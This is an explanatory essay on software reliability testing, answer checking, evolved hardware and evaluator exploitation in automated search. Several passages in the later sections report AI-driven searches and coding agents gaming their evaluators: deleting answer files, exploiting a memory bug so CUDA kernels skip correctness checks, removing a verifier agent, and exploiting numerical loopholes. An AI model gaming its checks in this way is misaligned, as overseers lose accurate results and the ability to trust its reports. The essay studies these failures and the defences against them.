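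The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure and that nobody chose the design because it passed those same tests. A search easily breaks the second assumption. If it produces 1,000 candidates that each fail 1% of the time, about 49 of them will pass 300 tests by luck, and the search will keep one of those. The rule of three would then wrongly put its failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Testers need inputs that the search did not use.

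### Life-critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, applies this kind of arithmetic to aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such systems often need a failure probability of no more than 10^−7 to 10^−9 over one to ten hours. At 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would need about 114 years before they could expect to see a single failure, and cost seldom allows more than ten copies.

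Butler and Finelli then considered two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. For a system that handles ten inputs per second, the target of 10^−9 per flight allows about three failures in 10^15 inputs. The fitted line reaches that rate after 23 bug fixes, but the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

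The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution per second, the probability of a system failure in an hour is about 10^−8. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, that probability could be as high as 1%.

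Different programmers can make the same mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing better programs wouldn't show whether they fail independently, because their joint failures would be too rare to observe. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. Voting among programs from separate searches has the same problem, and possibly a worse one, because the searches may share an evaluator and a language model.

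The one exception is that testing may be feasible even at these rates if a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can run it quickly. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the 10^−9 rate is only 16 days. Flight controllers handle ten or more inputs per second, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

The argument is about the limits of measurement, and it doesn't show that another method is better. Butler and Finelli point out that at such low failure rates, no experiment can show whether redundant versions or formal verification produces more reliable software. Engineers have to choose between them by reasoning.

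Later writers have mostly accepted the arithmetic but argued about what to do with it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, maintains that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is probably not practical in every case. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and engineers who only follow the standard may miss a chance to reduce a risk they could have measured.

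Another response combines tests with an argument about the design. Suppose a safety system has two channels and fails only if both fail on the same demand. Channel A is complex, and engineers test it. Channel B is simple enough that it may contain no faults. The probability that the system fails is at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B has any fault. If those are one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the product is one in 10 million. This calculation doesn't assume that two faulty programs fail on different inputs. But the figure for B is a judgement based on how engineers built and verified it, and the same misunderstanding of the system could make both figures too optimistic.

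### Checking each answer

Testing estimates how a design will behave on future inputs. If a program can check each answer as it arrives, users can reject wrong answers without relying on that estimate.

Some answers come with a certificate, which is extra information that makes them easy to check. For example, a program might report that 8,051 is not a prime number, which is hard to confirm by hand. If the program also gives the certificate 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, whether the program found the factors by a sound method or a lucky guess.

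In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a more general idea, program checking. A checker runs beside a program and must accept its answer if the program is correct on every input, and reject it with high probability if the current answer is wrong. It doesn't have to find faults that leave the current answer unaffected. For sorting, a checker can test whether each output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. With such a checker and an ordinary sorting algorithm as a backup, even an unreliable neural network couldn't deliver a wrongly sorted list. Engineers would still have to trust the checker and the backup, but both are short programs.

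A check is most useful when it takes much less work than the original task. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and multiplies B by r, then A by the result. It separately multiplies C by r. If C is right, the two final lists must be identical.

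For example, take a program that makes an error in the last entry of a 2 × 2 product:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)
- the program returns C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51)

With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. It also rejects C with r = (1, 1). With r = (1, 0) or (0, 0), r multiplies the wrong entry by zero and C passes, so the check catches this error half the time.

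Each round of the check catches a wrong C at least half the time. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in row i and column j. C passes only if row i of D multiplied by r gives zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing r's jth entry from 0 to 1 changes that result, so at most one of the two values can give zero. A wrong C therefore passes 30 rounds with a probability of at most 1/2^30, about one in a billion.

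Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, whereas the schoolbook method of multiplying two matrices takes n³. For matrices 10,000 wide, that is 9 billion multiplications for 30 rounds against a trillion for the product. (Computers usually round their numbers, so a practical checker has to allow for small differences.)

Thirty quick rounds thus give the one-in-a-billion assurance that would take 3 billion ordinary tests, because the checker supplies the randomness. The rule of three is valid only if the tests resemble future use, while Freivalds's bound holds for every pair of matrices, including pairs chosen to cause trouble, as long as the checker draws r after it receives C.

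Circle packing, which AlphaEvolve and its successors use as a benchmark, is even simpler to check. The task is to fit a fixed number of circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A proposed packing is a list of centres and radii. For 27 circles, a checker confirms that each circle is inside the square and that, for each of the 351 pairs, the centres are at least the sum of the two radii apart.

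An agent built on Claude set a record for packing 27 circles in 2026, according to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026). It raised the sum of the radii to 2.68598 from 2.68535, the record since 2011. A checking program that shares no code with the agent's solver confirms the packing in a fraction of a second, and Packomania, the site that keeps the records, has accepted it.

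The solver is unreliable, but that hardly matters because the checker shows which attempt to keep. Its first version cost $2.48 to produce and reached the new packing in 10% of attempts. Another $12 or so of self-improvement raised this to 14%. At that rate, 20 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The check doesn't show that the record is the best possible packing. That needs a different certificate, which exists for one part of the problem. Once the solver has fixed the centres, it can calculate the largest possible radii exactly. If there were only two circles, with centres 0.5 apart, the rule against overlap would limit the sum of their radii to 0.5, so any pair that reaches 0.5 is optimal. With more circles, a standard solver can return a weight for each rule, such that the weighted rules add up to a limit on the sum of the radii. But this limit applies to only one arrangement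 of centres, and nobody can list all the arrangements.

Many tasks have no quick check. For example, no short calculation can confirm that a photograph shows a harmless mole. Even when a check exists, the system needs something to fall back on if an answer fails it. A flight controller that must issue a command every tenth of a second can't wait for a solver to make 20 more attempts.

### An antenna and a circuit

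For a physical design, engineers usually have to rely on measurements. Two evolved devices show how much depends on what the measurements cover.

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5, three small satellites with antennas that a computer had evolved. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how the engineers used two evolutionary algorithms, which represented and evaluated antennas differently, and built the best antenna from each. While those antennas were going through flight-qualification testing, NASA changed the mission's requirements. The engineers adjusted the algorithms, mostly the evaluators, and within a month they had evolved two new designs and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one, which became part of the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

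NASA didn't need an explanation of each bend in the antenna's wire, because engineers could measure how well it sent and received at known frequencies and in known directions. An antenna's signal strength changes gradually with the angle, so a measurement in one direction helps predict the strength in nearby directions. Its behaviour also doesn't depend on what it did earlier. A modest number of measurements can therefore cover most of what the antenna will do, which is rarely true of software.

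The evolved circuit in Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) also performed almost perfectly when measured. Thompson evolved it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections a computer can reset at any time. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had 100 cells, no clock and no parts outside the chip. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

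Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set up the cells, and the population was 50. The computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. An earlier attempt scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and it failed because candidates got no partial credit. With graded scores, the best circuit's output improved from a constant 5 volts to clean switching in about 4,100 generations. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

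To see which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and watched for changes. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Several of those had no connecting path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. They probably acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Circuit designers normally prevent such effects, but the evaluator had no rule against them.

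The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip was exposed to during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population was nearly perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

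Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, saw a larger effect with a modern chip. They evolved a circuit that emits pulses at a set frequency and copied it to three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within 6% of one another. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two circuits did different jobs, but the handmade one clearly depended less on the particular chip.

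Thompson's score was accurate for a circuit in one corner of one chip, tested in one room. Testing another million tones in that room would have lowered the rule-of-three bound on the failure rate without giving any information about a different chip. Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favour circuits that work on all of them. He expected this to help, but noted that no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

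### Evidence from the mechanism

Thompson later found that whenever the circuit's input goes high, all the feedback loops settle into fixed states within about 20 nanoseconds. Because the loops reset on every cycle, the circuit is very unlikely to drift into strange behaviour after months of use. This assurance, which a five-second test can't give, didn't require a full explanation of the circuit. Thompson still couldn't explain why the output, when the input drops again, depends on how long the high period lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this effect, and Thompson could only guess that some unknown part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing charge.

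Someone who understands a mechanism can also calculate how often a rare failure will occur. Suppose a program misbehaves only when 30 particular input bits are all 1, and each bit is independently 1 half the time. Anyone who finds the line of code responsible can calculate that the failure rate is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion. A tester without the code would need about a billion tests on average to see one failure.

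The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to use a trained neural network's weights to estimate how often the network would behave catastrophically, even if no sample has ever triggered the behaviour. This would require estimators that work without running the network on examples, and tools that identify structure as training adds it to the weights. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Formal proof gives a stronger guarantee where someone can state the requirement exactly.

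### Tolerating errors

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Flint's sorting example. He suggested imagining a person in place of the neural network. Anyone would redesign a system that relied on a person to sort perfectly, and Shah thought the same response was right for a network. Nuclear reactors and factories already depend on people who make mistakes, and their designers plan for this.

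By the rule of three, a redesign that lets the system tolerate one wrong output in 1,000, instead of one in a billion, reduces the number of passes needed from 3 billion to 3,000.

Flint agreed that systems that tolerate errors are better but thought they were very hard to build at the level of single algorithms. Programmers assume that addition works and that a function for finding the largest number in a list returns the right answer. Hardly anyone writes software that would still work if these were sometimes wrong.

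Flint still wanted to look inside advanced AI systems to confirm the properties that must hold at every step, such as that no action pushes the atmosphere's temperature outside the range people can survive. If engineers can't list such properties for actions, Flint suggested, they might state one about how the system chooses its actions, such as that it always tries to do what people want.

Shah agreed that some guarantees would be desirable, but doubted that they would look like a strict condition on every output. He argued that an AI system wouldn't reconsider all its goals before each small action, and that it was unlikely to change the climate by accident, just as people don't accidentally jump into volcanoes. He was more concerned that a system's motivation might change in some strange situation, or drift as the world became less like its training. He accepted that the standard should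 be higher for AI systems because people will hand more decisions to them than to any one person, but he didn't think this meant every output must be correct.

Shah is right that needing perfect outputs usually means a system is badly designed. But designing a system to tolerate errors works best when the errors are independent. If each output has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a system that fails only after three wrong outputs in a row will fail about once in a billion tries. If an unusual situation makes every output wrong, requiring three in a row gives almost no protection. A change of motivation would cause linked errors like these, and tests drawn from ordinary use would probably not include the situation that triggers it. Flint's case for looking inside the system is therefore strongest for changes of motivation, which are the failures that worry Shah most.

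### Conditions for relying on a score

A score has to measure what people want from the design. The automated search that built a fast data store measured speed well, but the store lost updates. Search makes such a score harder to design, because it keeps whatever raises the score, including tricks nobody intended.

If a reliable check catches wrong answers and there is time to try again, the score doesn't have to predict how often the design will fail. Otherwise, the tests must match the conditions of use, and there must be enough of them to show that failures are as rare as the application requires.

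The evolved program for placing experts on GPUs comes close to meeting these conditions. Its score measured speed and balance directly, and a bad placement only leaves some chips idle. The main uncertainty is whether future loads will resemble the recorded ones, but operators can monitor the balance and switch back to the old algorithm if the balance gets worse. An evolved flight controller would have no such fallback if its only version failed in the air, and no feasible number of test flights could show that such failures were rare enough.

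## How do searches exploit a faulty evaluator, and what prevents it?

Evaluator exploitation, which many researchers call reward hacking, happens when a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. It differs from the overfitting seen in the agent scaffolds and contest programs, which did the task but less well than their scores indicated.

Selection spreads programs that exploit flaws in the evaluator. Suppose the best legitimate program in a run scores 0.8, but a bug gives a score of 1.0 to any program that crashes in a particular way. The first program to crash that way outranks every legitimate one, so the search uses it as a parent. Its descendants inherit the crash and replace the legitimate programs.

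A long search can find even a very rare bug in the evaluator. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers the bug, someone comparing ten handwritten designs will almost certainly miss it. A search of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of triggering it, a search of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a search of 100,000 is nearly certain to. An evaluator that worked well for years on human designs can therefore fail in its first long search. These figures treat candidates as independent, so they probably understate the risk. If half of a trick earns part of the false score, the search can keep that half and build the rest from it.

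### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list. A test that the output contained the same items as the input would have ruled this program out.

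In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One program deleted the files, so the test code had nothing to compare against and gave perfect scores to that program and the rest of the population.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the evaluator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

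Lehman and colleagues chose the accounts from 90 submissions, partly for their entertainment value, so the collection can't show how often exploitation occurs. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

### Missing checks in systems research

Language models write more sensible changes than random mutation does, but searches that use them still exploit faulty evaluators. Such exploitation also occurs outside evolutionary search. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, recorded explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code.

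Cheng and colleagues describe three failures from their searches for better systems code.

| Task | What the candidate did | What the evaluator did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Placing experts on GPUs | Gave zero weight to 97% of the experts, which made the load look well balanced | That every expert had at least one copy |
| Placing whole language models on shared GPUs | Deleted the variable holding the memory limit, then caught the resulting error and carried on | That the models fit in memory, using a limit the candidate couldn't change |
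| Copying data between clouds | Left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% | That every destination received all of the data |

Cheng and colleagues name the missing check only for the first task. The other two follow from what the programs got away with.

None of these checks is difficult to write, but people leave them out because a human programmer would never need them. An engineer asked to make a broadcast cheaper would take for granted that the whole broadcast must still be sent. An evaluator has to test for such requirements explicitly.

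In a fourth case, Cheng and colleagues measured the damage on a separate programming benchmark. They were evolving a team of language-model agents that write software together. An automatic reviewer looked for failures, including failures of verification, and each one it found lowered the team's score. Two searches with limited permissions raised the team's success rate on the benchmark from 40% to 47% and 53%. A third search, which could also change which agents were in the team, removed the agent that did the verifying. This left no verification failures to count, and the success rate fell to 30%.

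### Sakana's CUDA kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm this, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*.

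Sakana soon admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a trick of this kind works. The test first runs a trusted kernel, which leaves the right answer in memory. The candidate kernel does nothing. If the test reads the candidate's output from that same memory, it gets the right answer and records the candidate as correct and extremely fast.

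Sakana apologised, strengthened both the correctness test and the timing code, and said it would revise its paper and results. In its statement, copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, it described the new code as closing many of the loopholes, not all of them. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out an earlier warning sign, which was that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got wildly different results.

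### Numerical loopholes

A search can exploit a faulty evaluator even in mathematics, where requirements are exact, because the evaluator usually checks them with rounded numbers and at a limited number of points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited both approximations while working on the paper's 67 problems.

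One loophole came from checking a condition such as "this function is never negative" only at sample points. For example, cos(200πx) equals 1 at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, so it passes a test at those points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. If negative values improve the score, the search will tend to put them between the sample points.

Rounding error was another risk in a problem about seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, each of which must touch all the others. Two such cylinders touch when their central lines are exactly 2 apart, so the score added up the squared errors in those distances. When two lines are nearly parallel, the distance formula divides by a number close to zero, which can make rounding errors large. Georgiev and colleagues therefore required the lines to approach each other inside a cube with sides of length 100. AlphaEvolve then found an arrangement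 with a total error of about 10^−23 in two hours. With eight cylinders, the total error never fell below 0.003.

Georgiev and colleagues also had to block degenerate solutions. When searching for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance, a search can lower the error by crowding corners together, which makes their distances almost equal. They divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding made the score worse. The search reached three equidistant corners but not four.

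### Restricting what a candidate can change

The simplest safeguard is to prevent candidates from changing the evaluator. In the wireless system that Aït Aoudia and colleagues built, agents can run the evaluation tool but can't edit it. This restriction requires almost no extra work, and similar protection for the answer files would have stopped the GenProg program from deleting them.

A stronger version limits which lines the language model may edit. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite the whole file. The deleted memory limit and the incomplete broadcast both came from full rewrites, and keeping the memory limit outside the editable code would have protected it. A fixed evaluator around one small function also makes odd results easier to trace. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*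 (2026), this arrangement helped show when a perfect score came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

A search confined to small edits may never reach a design with a different structure. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, ShinkaEvolve was set to use full rewrites for 30% of changes. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Restricting edits also doesn't stop a candidate from exploiting flaws it can reach from within the permitted code. For example, a placement function can ignore 97% of the experts without any change to the code around it.

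### Adding invariants

An invariant is a condition that every candidate must meet, whatever its score. Cheng and colleagues fixed the expert-placement problem with an invariant that requires at least one copy of every expert. Invariants take little compute to check and don't restrict how the code is written, but each one blocks only a flaw that somebody has thought of.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their first search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They added a rule against this and ran the search again. The new results had excellent energies but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

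An invariant can also exclude good designs. The cube in the cylinder problem rules out any arrangement whose cylinders touch outside it.

Exact arithmetic has a similar drawback. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to place points and lines so that as many points as possible lie exactly on lines. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't check this reliably. It calculates 3 × 0.1 as 0.30000000000000004, so the point (0.1, 0.3) appears to miss the line y = 3x. Allowing a small tolerance would let the search count near misses as points on the line, so they used only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which a computer can check exactly. AlphaEvolve then readily found one of the main known constructions, but some arrangements of points and lines can't exist on a whole-number grid, so this search could never find them.

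### Held-out and adversarial tests

Held-out tests, which the search never uses, are a good defence against overfitting, as the contest programs showed. They are weaker against exploitation if they share the evaluator's flaw. Fresh load data would not have exposed the placement that ignored most experts, because the same scoring code would have scored it as well balanced again. Testers need a different kind of check, such as running the winner in the real system.

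The evidence that wider tests improve a search is also mixed. Cheng and colleagues say that training on one pattern of spot-machine availability made policies worse on other patterns. But their plots look much alike whether the search used 3% of the training data or all of it, and the three policies rank the same in both cases.

A search can also adapt to adversarial tests, which are designed to detect cheating. Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received them. When Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed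 the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates down each line of descent in the main environment, where the organisms had to replicate to survive.

### Repeating noisy measurements

When a program's score varies between runs, a search can select a program that scored well by luck. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate several times and using the median. If each measurement has a 1% chance of making a bad program look excellent, about ten of 1,000 bad candidates will look excellent after one measurement. With the median of three measurements, at least two must be flukes for a bad program to look excellent. This happens about 0.03% of the time, so the expected number falls to 0.3.

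This triples the computation needed for evaluation. But rejecting doubtful candidates early can be worse. On a network-control task with randomised timing, GEPA's quick first test rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. Cheng and colleagues say noise caused the test to reject some good ones.

Repetition only helps with random errors. The aircraft simulator would have reported zero force every time.

### Automated detection

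Vesper, the coding-agent system from Ishibashi and colleagues, uses a second language model as a detector, which reads each candidate's code and rejects candidates that appear to cheat. On the 26-circle packing problem, when the stronger of two models wrote the programs, the detector rejected 7.8% of candidates on average, or 16.6% when the agents could consult a record of earlier attempts. It rejected none from the weaker, cheaper model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models cheat more, but their evidence is the detector's own judgements from two runs per setting, with two models on one problem.

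Without the detector, the stronger model's runs produced scores above 10^10. Such scores are easy to recognise as invalid because the 26 circles must fit in a unit square without overlapping. Their total area is therefore at most 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. After the runs finished, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining score was 2.63599.

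The runs with the detector did no better, reaching 2.63599 without the record of attempts and 2.63110 with it. The paper says that detection helped the stronger model, but its table of best scores shows no gain. Detection also used part of a fixed token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The cheaper model had no detected cheating to remove, and its best score was lower in both settings that used the detector.

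A one-line calculation of the highest score possible without cheating therefore worked as well in this experiment as having a language model read hundreds of programs. The language model may be more useful on problems where nobody can calculate that limit, or where cheating raises the score only slightly, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How much work is a sound evaluator?

Problems with a clear numerical goal take little work to set up. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours per problem on average. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of the results, while the team took a day or two. Cheng and colleagues spent hours or days preparing each task. They believe that designing a solution by hand would take far longer, but they did not measure this.

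Both figures leave out earlier work. Several of Cheng and colleagues' searches used simulators that other researchers had built for published papers, and they say that a lightweight but faithful simulator of a system such as an operating system or a database is hard to build. The 31 doctoral students in systems research they surveyed spent about 42% of their time designing and evaluating algorithms. Search automates much of that work, but people still have to formulate the problem and build the evaluator, and a search needs more from the evaluator than a person would.

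Each time researchers discover an exploit after a run, they also have to repeat the search. This is a minor nuisance when a run takes a few hours and costs $30. But Aït Aoudia and colleagues' searches each took about four days on 16 GPUs and cost $2,500 in language-model fees, so three spoiled runs would add about 12 days and $7,500.

Building a reliable evaluator takes almost as much work as designing the solution directly when specifying a good answer requires as much knowledge as producing one. For example, a complete check of sorted output is about as long as a simple sorting program. A harder case is inferring underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. Marc Schoenauer's evolutionary search found layouts that scored very well on a standard criterion, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. Repairing that evaluator would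 require writing down what the expert knows about plausible geology, which is most of what an engineer would need to build the layouts directly.

Expert placement is at the other extreme. The simulator is short, adding the missing invariant takes one more rule, and neither contains any hint of the zigzag. Engineers can also reuse such an evaluator whenever the hardware or the load changes, which makes up for the work of writing it over time.

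## Why is exact computation hard to obtain by training or evolution?

A computation is exact if its output is right for every allowed input. A network that adds 20-digit numbers correctly 99.9999% of the time isn't exact, and neither is one that passes a billion random tests but fails on an untested pair. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) explain that ordinary training lowers the average loss over inputs from some distribution, whereas exactness requires zero loss on every input.

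A photo classifier that mislabels one image in 1,000 is still useful. The same error rate is much worse in a long calculation, where each step relies on the one before. If each step is correct with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about one in 22,000. A 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error requires an error rate of roughly one in 10 million per step.

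### Long carries

Long addition shows how a network can be very accurate without being exact. To add 4,725 and 5,275, a person starts on the right, adds 5 and 5 to get 10, writes 0 and carries 1. Each remaining column adds up to 9, so the carry brings each total to 10, and the answer is 10,000. If the first number were 4,724, there would be no carry and the answer would be 9,999, so changing the last digit by one changes every digit of the answer.

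Carries this long are very rare in random numbers. A carry starts in a column whose digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs. It passes through a column only if the digits there add up to exactly 9, which happens for ten pairs. When two random 20-digit numbers are added, the probability that a carry starts in the last column and crosses the other 19 is therefore 0.45 × 10^−19. At a billion random tests per second, one such sum would appear about every 700 years on average.

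Suppose a network can pass a carry through six columns but no further. It would get only about one in 1.7 million random 20-digit sums wrong, so a million random tests would more likely than not find no mistake.

Random training examples for addition rarely contain long carries, so a network that handles long carries and one that drops them have almost the same loss. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal in favour of the better network. Evolutionary search has the same problem, because the two candidates get almost identical scores. With parity, by contrast, the scores give no guidance from the start. A designer can add long carries to the evaluator, but only after realising that carries are the difficulty. On a less familiar task, nobody may know which rare inputs matter.

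### The Neural GPU

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) seemed to show that training could produce an exact multiplication algorithm. It introduced a network that stores its input in a row of cells and repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The number of updates grows with the length of the input, so longer numbers get more computation.

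"Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms" describes the Neural GPU, a recurrent network trained to add or multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The best networks made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. A more conventional recurrent network with attention, which had more than six times as many weights, scored 73% on 25-bit addition and 0% on 100-bit addition. But each Neural GPU result was the best of 729 training runs, and usually only a few of those runs generalised to 2,000 bits.

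Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that their trained networks got more than 99% of random sums right, even at lengths far beyond the training data. But most networks for decimal addition became unreliable once a carry had to cross more than about six digits, which happens too rarely in random sums for those tests to reveal the problem. Adding long carries to the training data, where numbers had 20 digits, usually taught the networks to handle carries of length 20 but not 30.

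Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder with 1,121 random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, that length was 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that reached 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

Their multiplication networks also failed on some very easy problems. One gave the right answer to 2 × 2 but not when 99 zeros preceded each 2. Networks trained from different seeds failed on different easy problems, so averaging several networks could remove those errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

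Later networks did better. Every model in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) kept its error below 1% on inputs 100 times as long as those in training. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a 321-weight network that trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors at any tested length up to 4,096 bits. It succeeded with all ten random seeds, while an 81-weight version succeeded with three.

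The 321-weight network is good evidence that training can find an exact rule, or something very close to one, when the architecture suits the task. Training succeeded partly because people chose an architecture that applies one small local rule at every position.

### Language models on long sums

Early chatbots were poor at arithmetic. Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They argued that language models match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of following a general procedure.

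Models from 2025 still made many mistakes on long additions. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave each of several models 10,000 additions, 100 at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. The first was misaligning the two numbers. The second was carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These carrying mistakes looked mostly independent, so if each such column had a probability p of a mistake, a sum with n of them had a probability of about (1 − p)^n of being right, as in the compounding calculation.

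Some errors depended on details unrelated to arithmetic. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, since it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made some errors because it either didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

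Models from late 2026 are far better even without tools. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 20 problems at each of several lengths. The models could reason before answering, with a budget of 32,768 tokens (fragments of text), and Mohsenvand describes a setup with no calculator or code.

| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
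| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Most of Gemini's errors came from running out of tokens. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and looked just like the right ones, so a user would have had no warning. If Claude's errors on the 1,000-digit sums were independent slips in single columns, its score implies about one slip in 6,000 columns. Even a perfect score on 20 problems only puts a model's failure rate below about 14%.

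### What trained networks compute

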